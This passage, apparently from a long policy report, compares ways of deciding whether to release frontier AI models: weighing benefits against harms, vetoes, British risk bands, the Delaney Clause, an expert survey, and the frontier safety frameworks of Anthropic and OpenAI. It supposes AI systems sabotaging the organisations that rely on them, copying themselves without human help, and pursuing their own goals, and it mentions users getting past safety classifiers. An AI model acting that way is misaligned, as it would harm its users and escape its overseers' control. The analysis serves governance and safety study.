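|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 10,600 | +9,400 |
| 5.6% | 11,200 | 11,200 | about 0 |
| 3% | 6,000 | 11,580 | −5,580 |

Changing this assumption from 10% to 3% turns a large gain into a large loss. The break-even share is also uncertain because it depends on the estimate of harm. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed Righetti's work, and their median estimate was 8,000 deaths a year with the model rather than 14,000. With their estimate, the break-even share is only 2.9%, so releasing the model would bring a very small gain if the true share were 3%. At the top of Righetti's range, 305,000 deaths a year, vaccines would have to avert 60% of all epidemic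 deaths for release to break even.

Comparing public release only with no release also overstates the case for public release. Giving the model only to vetted vaccine laboratories might achieve nine-tenths of the benefit without helping lone attackers. Total deaths would then be about 183,800 a year, nearly 8,800 fewer than with public release. Withholding a model from the public therefore forgoes much less benefit if the people who would do the most good with it can still use it.

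### Small conveniences and tiny probabilities

Adding everything up allows many trivial benefits to outweigh a catastrophe. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million per death. At that rate, a 0.1% annual chance of an epidemic that kills a million people has an expected cost of $8.3 billion a year. If the model gave a billion people $20 worth of convenience each, such as by helping them write emails faster, the benefit would be $20 billion. Net balancing would then permit release, though many people would find it monstrous to risk a million lives for that convenience.

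Balancers can point out that societies already accept some deaths for convenience when they permit cars. A balancer who finds the epidemic case different can refuse to count minor benefits against deaths, and weigh only lives saved against lives lost. That removes the problem of the emails, but someone then has to decide which benefits are serious enough to count. Curing blindness surely counts, and relieving chronic pain probably does, but it is hard to say where the list should end.

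Tiny probabilities cause a different problem, because no test of a model can distinguish a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing eight billion people from a one-in-a-hundred-million chance. The first adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, two-thirds of the harm in Righetti's central estimate, while the second adds only 80. The least reliable number in the sum could therefore decide the result. The same is true of benefits, because a balancer could also claim a one-in-a-million chance that the model prevents human extinction.

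A developer could ignore risks with probabilities below some minimum, but many releases could each carry a risk just under it, and those risks would add up, as they do under a veto. The developer could also publish the total with and without the most speculative items. Outsiders could then see whether the decision depends on those items, though the developer would still have to choose which total to use.

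### When a heavy weight becomes a veto

The balancers' main reply to both objections is to give catastrophic harm extra weight. In the biology case, suppose each added attack death counts w times as much as a death from a natural pandemic. If vaccines avert a share x of deaths, release passes only if

200,000x > w × (12,000 − 14,000x).

With equal weights, x must be above 5.6%. With a weight of 2, it must be above 10.5%, so the model that averts 10% of deaths no longer passes. With a weight of 10, it must be above 35%.

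Whether a weight of 10 still leaves room for balancing depends on how much benefit models can provide. If nobody believed that a model could avert more than 20% of epidemic deaths, any weight above about 4.3 would block every model with this much biological risk. The developer would still record benefits, but no realistic benefit could change the decision. The weight would then be a veto in practice, and it would be more honest to state it as a limit.

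Commey's model has the same feature. It subtracts a penalty for losses that a developer cannot reverse. Under the illustrative assumptions, this penalty is 0.38 for open weights with safeguards. If it rose above about 0.73, controlled access would score higher than that form of publication. With a large enough penalty, controlled access would score higher regardless of the evidence about how quickly attackers could find a substitute.

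Below that point, evidence can still change the result of a weighted balance. With a weight of 3, the model in the biology case needs to avert 15% of epidemic deaths to justify release, so good evidence that it would avert 18% could reverse a refusal. Under a veto, the developer would have no reason to look for that evidence.

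## Rules that set limits first and weigh afterwards

A combined rule gives the developer a reason to look for evidence about benefits, but only for options that stay within every limit. The rule can stop both the publication of Model X, which net balancing permits, and the release of Model Y, which a veto permits.

To apply the rule, the developer lists its options, such as publishing the weights, hosting the model or withholding it. For each option a, B(a) is the benefit and Rᵢ(a) is the risk in domain i. The developer chooses the option with the greatest

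B(a) − [R₁(a) + … + Rₙ(a)]

among those for which Rᵢ(a) ≤ Tᵢ for every i.

Withholding adds no benefit and no risk, so it always passes the limits and scores zero. For Model X, the limits rule out publication, and hosted access scores 51, which beats withholding. For Model Y, release passes the limits but scores −9, so the developer withholds the model.

### The British three-band scheme

British safety regulators have worked with a rule of this kind for decades. In 1986 Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so for nuclear power and later extended the scheme to other hazards. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three bands:

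- **Unacceptable:** HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue.
- **Tolerable:** people live with the risk for the sake of the benefits, and the operator must make it as low as reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable:** the risk is so small that HSE doesn't usually ask for more.

ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) applies the same bands to nuclear sites, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now oversees. The main figures are yearly chances of death:

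| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a member of the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| An industrial accident that kills 50 or more (HSE) | 1 in 5,000 | No figure |
| A nuclear accident that kills 100 or more (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

In the middle band, operators must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, a test that comes from a 1949 court ruling. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees as clearly grossly disproportionate, but not spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. For high risks, ONR starts from the position that a measure may cost up to ten times the value of the harm it prevents. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP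 Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for chemical sites, assumed that this ratio should rise as a risk approaches the unacceptable band.

The middle band is therefore more cautious than the formula above. If Model X's biology limit were 15 instead of 5, both publication and hosting would pass, and publication would win under the formula by 53 to 51. Hosting would win under the British test, because it gives up 10 units of benefit to avoid 8 units of harm, and a ratio of 1.25 is far from grossly disproportionate.

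### Moving an AI release through the bands

The biology model in Righetti's estimate would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Spread across eight billion people, that is an extra risk of 1.5 in a million per person each year, barely above the broadly acceptable level. The individual limit for the public would rule out the release only if it added 800,000 expected deaths a year, so the limit offers almost no protection against a pandemic.

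Under the limit on multiple deaths, however, the release is unacceptable. In Righetti's model, it raises the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker by 0.85 percentage points, or about 1 in 118. That is more than 40 times HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people.

If the developer restricted the model to vetted laboratories and cut the added chance to 1 in 20,000, the release would move into the tolerable band. The developer would then have to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth. HSE gives no lower boundary for multiple deaths, but ONR sets its own at a hundredth of its upper limit. If the same ratio applied to HSE's limit, the risk would become broadly acceptable at 1 in 500,000.

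Regulators did not design these figures for AI. HSE says its 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites. ONR doesn't use the numerical framework for security threats, because numerical risk estimates cannot capture the deliberate planning of an "intelligent adversary" well. It judges those threats qualitatively, based on who might attack, which targets are attractive and how bad the consequences could be. The numbers therefore suit AI accidents better than the deliberate misuse at issue in the biology case.

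British limits also seldom affect decisions. HSE says they "rarely bite" because most industries do far better. In 1999/2000, for example, construction workers had a yearly risk of death of 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit. Most of the regulators' work is in the middle band. The exact position of a limit would matter much more for a developer whose models come close to it. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidance for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

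### How to derive a limit for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to the harm it could cause. They use the model to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.

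A simple risk model for a biological attack might be

added yearly risk ≈ attempts per year × uplift × chance that a success causes mass deaths.

Suppose four groups a year would make an attempt with the model's help, and one success in 100 would lead to mass deaths. If the model raised each group's chance of success by 25 percentage points, the level at which it counts as intolerable under the Berkeley thresholds, it would add 4 × 0.25 × 0.01, or 1 percentage point, to the annual risk of mass deaths. If society accepted only 0.1 points, the capability threshold would have to be 2.5 points. Safeguards that stopped nine attempts in ten would bring it back to 25. The inputs are invented, but the example shows why a capability threshold means little without an estimate of how many people would try. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause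 large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was, which can make limits too strict.

Choosing the acceptable level of risk involves three further judgments, one of which is how to trade harms against benefits. Maritime regulators took from aviation a ratio of how much benefit, measured by company revenue, society expects in return for one death. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it may not reflect scientific advances.

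A regulator also has to decide how much the cost of safety should matter. It can loosen the risk limit when safeguards are expensive, or follow the British approach, in which cost counts only once the risk is below a fixed upper limit.

The last issue is how to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues favour a wider safety margin when the harm is more severe and harder to reverse. The Dutch nuclear industry goes further and tightens its limit faster than the death toll rises. It caps the yearly probability of accidents that kill 10 × N people at 1 in 100,000 divided by N², which comes to one in a quadrillion for a million deaths. Dividing by N instead would give one in 10 billion. No test of an AI model could show whether it met either limit. Copying other industries would not settle which limit to choose, because their yearly limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one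 in a million to one in 100 billion.

Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Crossing one might oblige the company to run more tests, or to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to block release. A company could keep a capability threshold that looks too loose by its own risk estimates if it distrusts those estimates or if the capability brings substantial benefits.

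### The shadow price of a limit

Balancers argue that anyone who sets a limit has already traded safety against benefits. The rate of that trade is the limit's shadow price, which is the net benefit a developer gives up when the limit is tightened by one unit.

With hosted access, Model X's filter reduces its biology risk to 4. A stricter filter would reduce the risk further but would refuse more legitimate questions. In this invented example, cyber and fraud harms stay at 35 for as long as the model is available:

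| Biology limit | Best option | Benefit | Net benefit | Shadow price of the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Present filter, risk 4 | 90 | 51 | |
| 4 | Present filter, risk 4 | 90 | 51 | 0 |
| 3 | Stricter filter, risk 3 | 87 | 49 | 2 |
| 2 | Stricter filter, risk 2 | 81 | 44 | 5 |
| 1 | Strictest filter, risk 1 | 66 | 30 | 14 |
| 0 | Withhold | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Tightening the limit from 5 to 4 loses no benefit because the present filter already complies. A regulator who knows these figures and chooses 2 over 3 gives up 6 units of benefit to avoid one unit of biological harm, but declines to give up another 15 to avoid one more. This choice implies that a unit of biological harm counts between 6 and 15 times as much as a unit of benefit. A balancer who counted it 10 times as much would choose the same filter.

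The two methods can select different filters when a better model is developed. If the next model offered twice the benefit at every filter setting, with the same risks, a weight of 10 would favour the filter that leaves a risk of 3, but the limit would still require the one that leaves a risk of 2. A balancer would consider the stricter choice a mistake, because the additional benefit is real.

Supporters of a veto can accept that setting a limit involves weighing benefits against risks and still object to repeating that weighing at every launch, when the company has most reason to excuse the risk. Koessler and colleagues think benefits should count when a limit is set, even if they don't count when it is applied. They would also prefer regulators to set the limits, because companies do not bear most of the harm. The EU's acceptance criteria likewise require developers to decide beforehand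 what risks they will accept.

HSE's 50-death criterion is an example of weighing risks in public. It comes from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risks to people living nearby, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. HSE then used that level as a guide for other major sites.

The reply is persuasive about who should do the weighing and when, but it has two weaknesses. First, whoever sets the limit must guess the benefits of models that don't exist yet, so the limit will need revision. A regulator could revise it on a fixed schedule, when no particular launch depends on the result. Second, a company that cannot move the limit has more reason to produce a low estimate of risk, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. Their proposal also gives up part of the advantage of setting limits first. It lets a company keep a loose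 threshold because of a capability's benefits, so the company is again weighing those benefits with its own product at stake.

### What happened to a limit of zero

In 1958 the US Congress adopted the Delaney Clause, which deems a food additive unsafe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". In the terms of the table above, this set the limit at 0, and regulators could not consider how small the risk was or how useful the additive might be.

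As laboratory methods improved, chemists found ever smaller traces of such substances in food. The clause therefore covered more products, although neither its wording nor the food had changed. Regulators looked for ways around the clause. According to Michigan State University, the US Food and Drug Administration allows an ingredient that contains a minimal trace of a possible carcinogen, provided the ingredient itself does not cause cancer. In 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency similarly exempted pesticides with insignificant cancer risks, but a federal appeals court overturned that policy in 1992 because it contradicted the plain meaning of the clause.

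The clause also left a large gap. It applied to pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food, but a different law covered raw produce. The National Academies' *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) explains that regulators had to consider a pesticide's benefits under the raw-food law but could not consider them under the clause. Mintzer and Osteen (1997), in *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in Food*, note that the same residue could face a zero-risk standard in one food and a more lenient one in another. FoodReview, a US Department of Agriculture magazine, reported that even strict enforcement of the clause would remove only about 55% of the estimated cancer risk from pesticides in the diet. The rest came from foods the clause did not cover.

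Congress replaced this arrangement in 1996, and no one in the House voted against the change. The new law removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required all of them, in raw and processed food alike, to meet a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". It kept a limited exception for pesticides with important benefits, but Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* predicted that regulators would seldom, if ever, use it. Congress thus gave up both the zero-risk rule for pesticides in processed food and the routine weighing of benefits for those in raw food. The Delaney Clause still applies to other food additives.

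A limit of zero uplift would cause the same problem for AI. A study with enough participants could detect a tiny uplift from almost any capable model, so better testing would block more releases even if the models were no more dangerous. A limit above zero avoids this. AI rules could also have a similar gap in coverage. A strict limit on hosted models would achieve little if open-weight models with the same capabilities faced a looser one.

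### What experts say they want

Researchers from Oxford University, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD surveyed experts on these ideas in autumn 2024 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some questions.

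| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies should pause development and deployment if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between those levels, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
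| Cost-benefit analysis should help justify risk thresholds | 0.59 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule against deployment | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts supported each part of the British scheme. They also supported a pause at a red line, which the survey defined as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. However, they were neutral on an automatic stop based on an estimated likelihood of harm. These views fit Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds while risk estimates remain poor.

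The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Schuett, who led the survey, had already written a paper with Anderljung and Koessler that set out much of the framework the questions covered. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. They never directly asked whether thresholds were appropriate.

A parallel public consultation drew only 45 participants, who volunteered and so do not represent the public. Nineteen of them saw value in capability thresholds, and 13 discussed risk thresholds. Three named self-replication as a red line. One participant objected to risk thresholds, arguing that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

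### Tiers for open-weight models

Özcan and colleagues apply the combined approach to open weights. Under their proposal, developers would assess each model against safety thresholds and could still publish most models openly. If a model exceeded a threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, the developer could let credentialed researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that prevents them from obtaining the weights.

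The thresholds determine which kinds of access are available, and benefits help decide whether to offer restricted access to a model that is too dangerous to publish. Letting verified researchers download the weights is riskier than giving them access through a sandbox, because they could leak the weights, while the developer can close a sandbox. For a model whose misuse could cause a pandemic, verified downloads may be nearly as risky as publication unless the researchers' security is very good.

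Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, in which case most of the world would not have access to them.

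## What AI developers' own policies say

AI developers have mostly written their own limits. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 assessment by Williams and Freund on the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) website.

Anthropic and OpenAI started with similar rules, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities and barred the release of a model until those safeguards were ready. OpenAI still has its rule, but Anthropic gave up most of its own in February 2026 and now publishes a judgment on whether the benefits justify the risks it creates.

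| Policy | What blocks release | Can safeguards lift the block? | Do benefits count? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | Safeguards weaker than the model's capabilities require | Yes | No | Anthropic's leaders |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No general limit on risk, but chemical and biological protections must stay in place | Not applicable | Yes, in the risk-benefit determination | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust |
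| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | A "High" capability without adequate safeguards; a "Critical" one also stops development | Yes | Not in the release test | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Residual risk above "acceptable" levels | Yes | Not in the release test | OpenAI, advised by the same group |

### Anthropic's pause commitment

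Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* set AI Safety Levels, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic could build such a model before it could build the safeguards, it had to wait. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), quotes the original text: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

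This was a conditional red-line veto, which Anthropic could lift by improving its safeguards but not by making the model more useful. A footnote let Anthropic loosen its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and the second version widened that exception to include cases where rivals had weaker protections.

Anthropic revised the policy three times before replacing it. The changelog in Anthropic's current policy records what moved:

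- **October 2024:** Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It dropped a required sixfold buffer between its models and the thresholds, because the science of testing could not support so precise a figure. The ability to survive and copy itself without human help had automatically called for stronger safeguards. It now prompted further evaluation and faster work on those safeguards instead.
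- **March 2025:** Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop weapons. It also withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below.
- **May 2025:** Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Its explanation was that biological misuse would more probably come from many users getting past the safeguards than from a stolen model.

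Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards that same month. Each revision had a stated reason, and some may have improved the policy, since a fixed buffer is of little use if nobody can measure the distance. But Anthropic was rewriting its own limits shortly before they applied, which fixing limits in advance is supposed to prevent. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic changed requirements "when inconvenient".

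Looking back on the policy, Anthropic (2026) credited the ASL-3 requirement with pushing it to develop more accurate classifiers, the filters that screen questions and answers. It also found that it could implement the whole standard at a reasonable cost. As far as the public record of the policy shows, the veto served as a deadline for safety engineering and never had to block a release.

### What version 3.0 removed

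Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Its main argument for the change is that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. It says that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the old rule created bad incentives.

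Anthropic also said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous in practice than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

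Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the safeguards for later levels looked very hard for one company to build. A report by the research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the later levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

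The ambiguity is a good reason not to rely on precise thresholds, but it gives little support for weighing risks against benefits instead. A developer that cannot tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon also cannot tell how much benefit would justify releasing it. The case for weighing risks against benefits therefore depends mainly on the argument about rivals.

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this division:

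| Capability | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against state-level theft |
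| Sabotage by AI systems that organisations rely on | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not sabotage their users in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating research, especially AI research | Carry out security projects, log all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and publish the results | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious employees and the AI systems' own goals |

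The right-hand column keeps the old policy's ambitious goals, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting them unilaterally. Williams and Freund point out that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the earlier policy required an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic now only recommends such an argument, and at a higher level of capability. It also now recommends security against state-level theft, which it had previously committed to. Version 3.0 no longer lists nuclear and radiological weapons among the risks, and it doesn't mention cyber operations, which the previous version had kept under assessment.

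The exact wording of the research threshold matters. One way for a model to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which is a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would then mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year, not 18-fold.

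Anthropic changed this definition again in July 2026. The threshold does not apply if AI only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, however large AI's contribution was. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not evidence of that.

### The risk-benefit determination

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes each serious threat, the evidence about Anthropic's models, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic must then say whether it believes those risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" and, if so, explain why.

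This is the clearest use of net balancing in a leading developer's policy, though it is looser than the rule at the beginning. Anthropic promises only an explanation and does not commit to a particular action if the answer is no. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide what to do about development and deployment. They then send their decision and the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major part in the decision to go ahead.

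Anthropic does not write a full Risk Report for each release. If it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require it to weigh the benefits again at that point.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, contains the first determination. It rates the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic concludes that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to carry out "a number of potentially beneficial activities".

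The benefits the report lists include giving priority to especially beneficial uses of AI, which could cover the medicines and software repairs that supporters of net balancing have in mind. The others come from Anthropic's place in the industry, which lets it show that safer practices are workable and inform the world about AI. The report does not quantify any of these benefits.

The verbal ratings also don't let a reader calculate expected harm. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, and a 1 in a million chance comes to 10. Either chance could reasonably be called very low. The February determination was an easy case, because a rule with limits would probably have permitted the same activities if the ratings were right. It therefore gives little idea of what Anthropic would do with a model that was both very useful and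 very dangerous.

Another difficulty is that the February report assesses Anthropic's activities as a whole, so one model's benefits can offset another's net harm. Suppose a company hosts Model X, with a net benefit of 51, and also releases Model Y, with a net benefit of −9. Its activities pass with a combined net benefit of 42, although it would do better to withhold Model Y. The policy partly guards against this by requiring an assessment of each model that a report covers, but it lets Anthropic group similar models together. And if the main benefit is the company's position at the frontier, Anthropic can credit part of that benefit to almost any release that helps it stay there.

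Outsiders get a limited view of the reasoning. Anthropic may redact the public version of its report but must disclose that it has, and it shares the full text with at least 200 employees. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the research threshold and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release.

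### How fixed the chemical and biological protections are

In Anthropic's current policy, the protections against chemical and biological weapons most resemble a veto. Anthropic commits to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, controlling which trusted users may bypass them, continuing to search for ways around them, and guarding the model against theft. Under the policy, it can change the details of these protections but not weaken them overall, and this commitment does not depend on any estimate of benefits.

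If these protections are a limit, then Anthropic roughly combines the two approaches by keeping the safeguards and then asking whether the remaining risk is worthwhile. But the limit doesn't cap the risk itself, which could rise with every promised protection in place if attackers found a reliable way past the classifiers or a much more capable model made each failure more harmful. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation for the industry here, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who adapt.

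Williams and Freund note that, with the old language gone, it is also unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even these commitments. Version 3.1, issued in April 2026, clarified that the company may pause whenever it thinks this wise, and Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It has committed to delay only in some situations, which depend on what its competitors are doing.

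### Two verdicts on Anthropic's change

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but viewed it more favourably after studying it. They worry most that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have brought public criticism and perhaps action from regulators. They think a report that admits to a high risk but defends the release anyway would not cause the same reaction. They also fear that companies that copied Anthropic's framework will now weaken their own without copying the new reports.

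Williams and Freund nevertheless think that Anthropic chose the best of its three options when it dropped the commitment openly and published more about its decisions. They prefer this option partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the commitment and paused, it would have fallen behind. Keeping the commitment but using the exception for rivals would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund also value the Risk Reports for covering models that the company uses only internally, and they stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

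Their approval has limits, since Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest that it could have promised a minimum level of staffing for safety work or required the board to approve deployment of any model above a certain capability level. If the real problem is that no company can safely act alone, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should press harder for regulation than it has.

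Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the old policy in practice, but he does not think honesty settles the matter. People relied on the earlier promise when they decided whether to support the company or work for it, and Anthropic benefited from their trust. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it, but he would still hold the company to account for breaking it.

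Mowshowitz concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", so outsiders can only decide whether to trust Anthropic's leaders. He expects them to release models almost regardless of which safeguards are available, and promises to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever accepts a long and costly pause. He also quotes Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, who admits that the company misjudged how the politics of AI would develop. Bowman thinks the new commitments still have some force, partly because they let third parties check more of Anthropic's risks and safeguards.

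Mowshowitz's conclusion is too strong if taken literally. Anthropic has committed to regular reports, the chemical and biological protections, and outside review in some cases, and a failure to do any of these would be easy to see. But it no longer has a general commitment to withhold a model because the risk is too high. An outsider who found a required safeguard missing could call the release a breach of the old policy, whereas a high-risk release can fully comply with the new one if Anthropic reports the risk and explains why it went ahead.

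Even the remaining commitments can be revised. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic issued four amended versions in the five months after February 2026. Some tightened the policy; in April, for example, the trust gained the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. But the July version let fewer staff see the unredacted reports, to protect secrecy.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

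OpenAI has kept the conditional veto. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped the lower grades and set two capability thresholds in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full process of making a biological threat without human help |
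| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 |

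If a model reaches High capability in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. High capability in self-improvement requires only tighter security. At the Critical level, safeguards must also be in place during development. The 2025 text does not describe safeguards strong enough for that level, and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified some.

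OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders and specialists, makes the first judgment. It considers the model's capabilities, how they could cause harm, how well the safeguards work, and the risk already present from other companies' models. The framework's introduction mentions benefits such as cures and better cyber defence, but benefits are not among the factors the group considers, so a promising drug-discovery tool gets no extra allowance for biological risk.

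The weak point is the word "sufficiently", to which OpenAI attaches no probability or number of deaths. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by an outside critic, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves open how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. An undefined standard also lets a model's expected benefits influence the decision indirectly. Members of the group who believed that a model would save many lives might accept a safeguard as sufficient when they would otherwise have asked for more, and the written decision would not show it. Anthropic's determination at least requires the company to state that it is making such a trade-off.

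The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The framework also allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, subject to several conditions.

A veto covers only the risks on its list, and OpenAI's criteria keep that list short. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what was possible with the tools of about 2021. Its harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under these criteria, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks in 2025 and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. The Berkeley thresholds for discrimination and job losses would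 have little chance of qualifying, because those harms build up gradually. Requiring a risk to be measurable is understandable in a rule that depends on tests, but it prevents a grave danger that nobody knows how to test for from triggering the veto.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but a model reached that level first. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity and promised to "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and said the safeguards were sufficient for release. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the structured safety arguments that it now thinks should precede major training runs, according to *Towards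 safety cases for frontier AI training*.

The Critical threshold has therefore turned out to be conditional, like the High one. The text always allowed work to resume once OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. That condition is in the first half of the sentence that says "halt further development", and readers who took the phrase for an absolute red line overlooked it.

### OpenAI's framework for regulators

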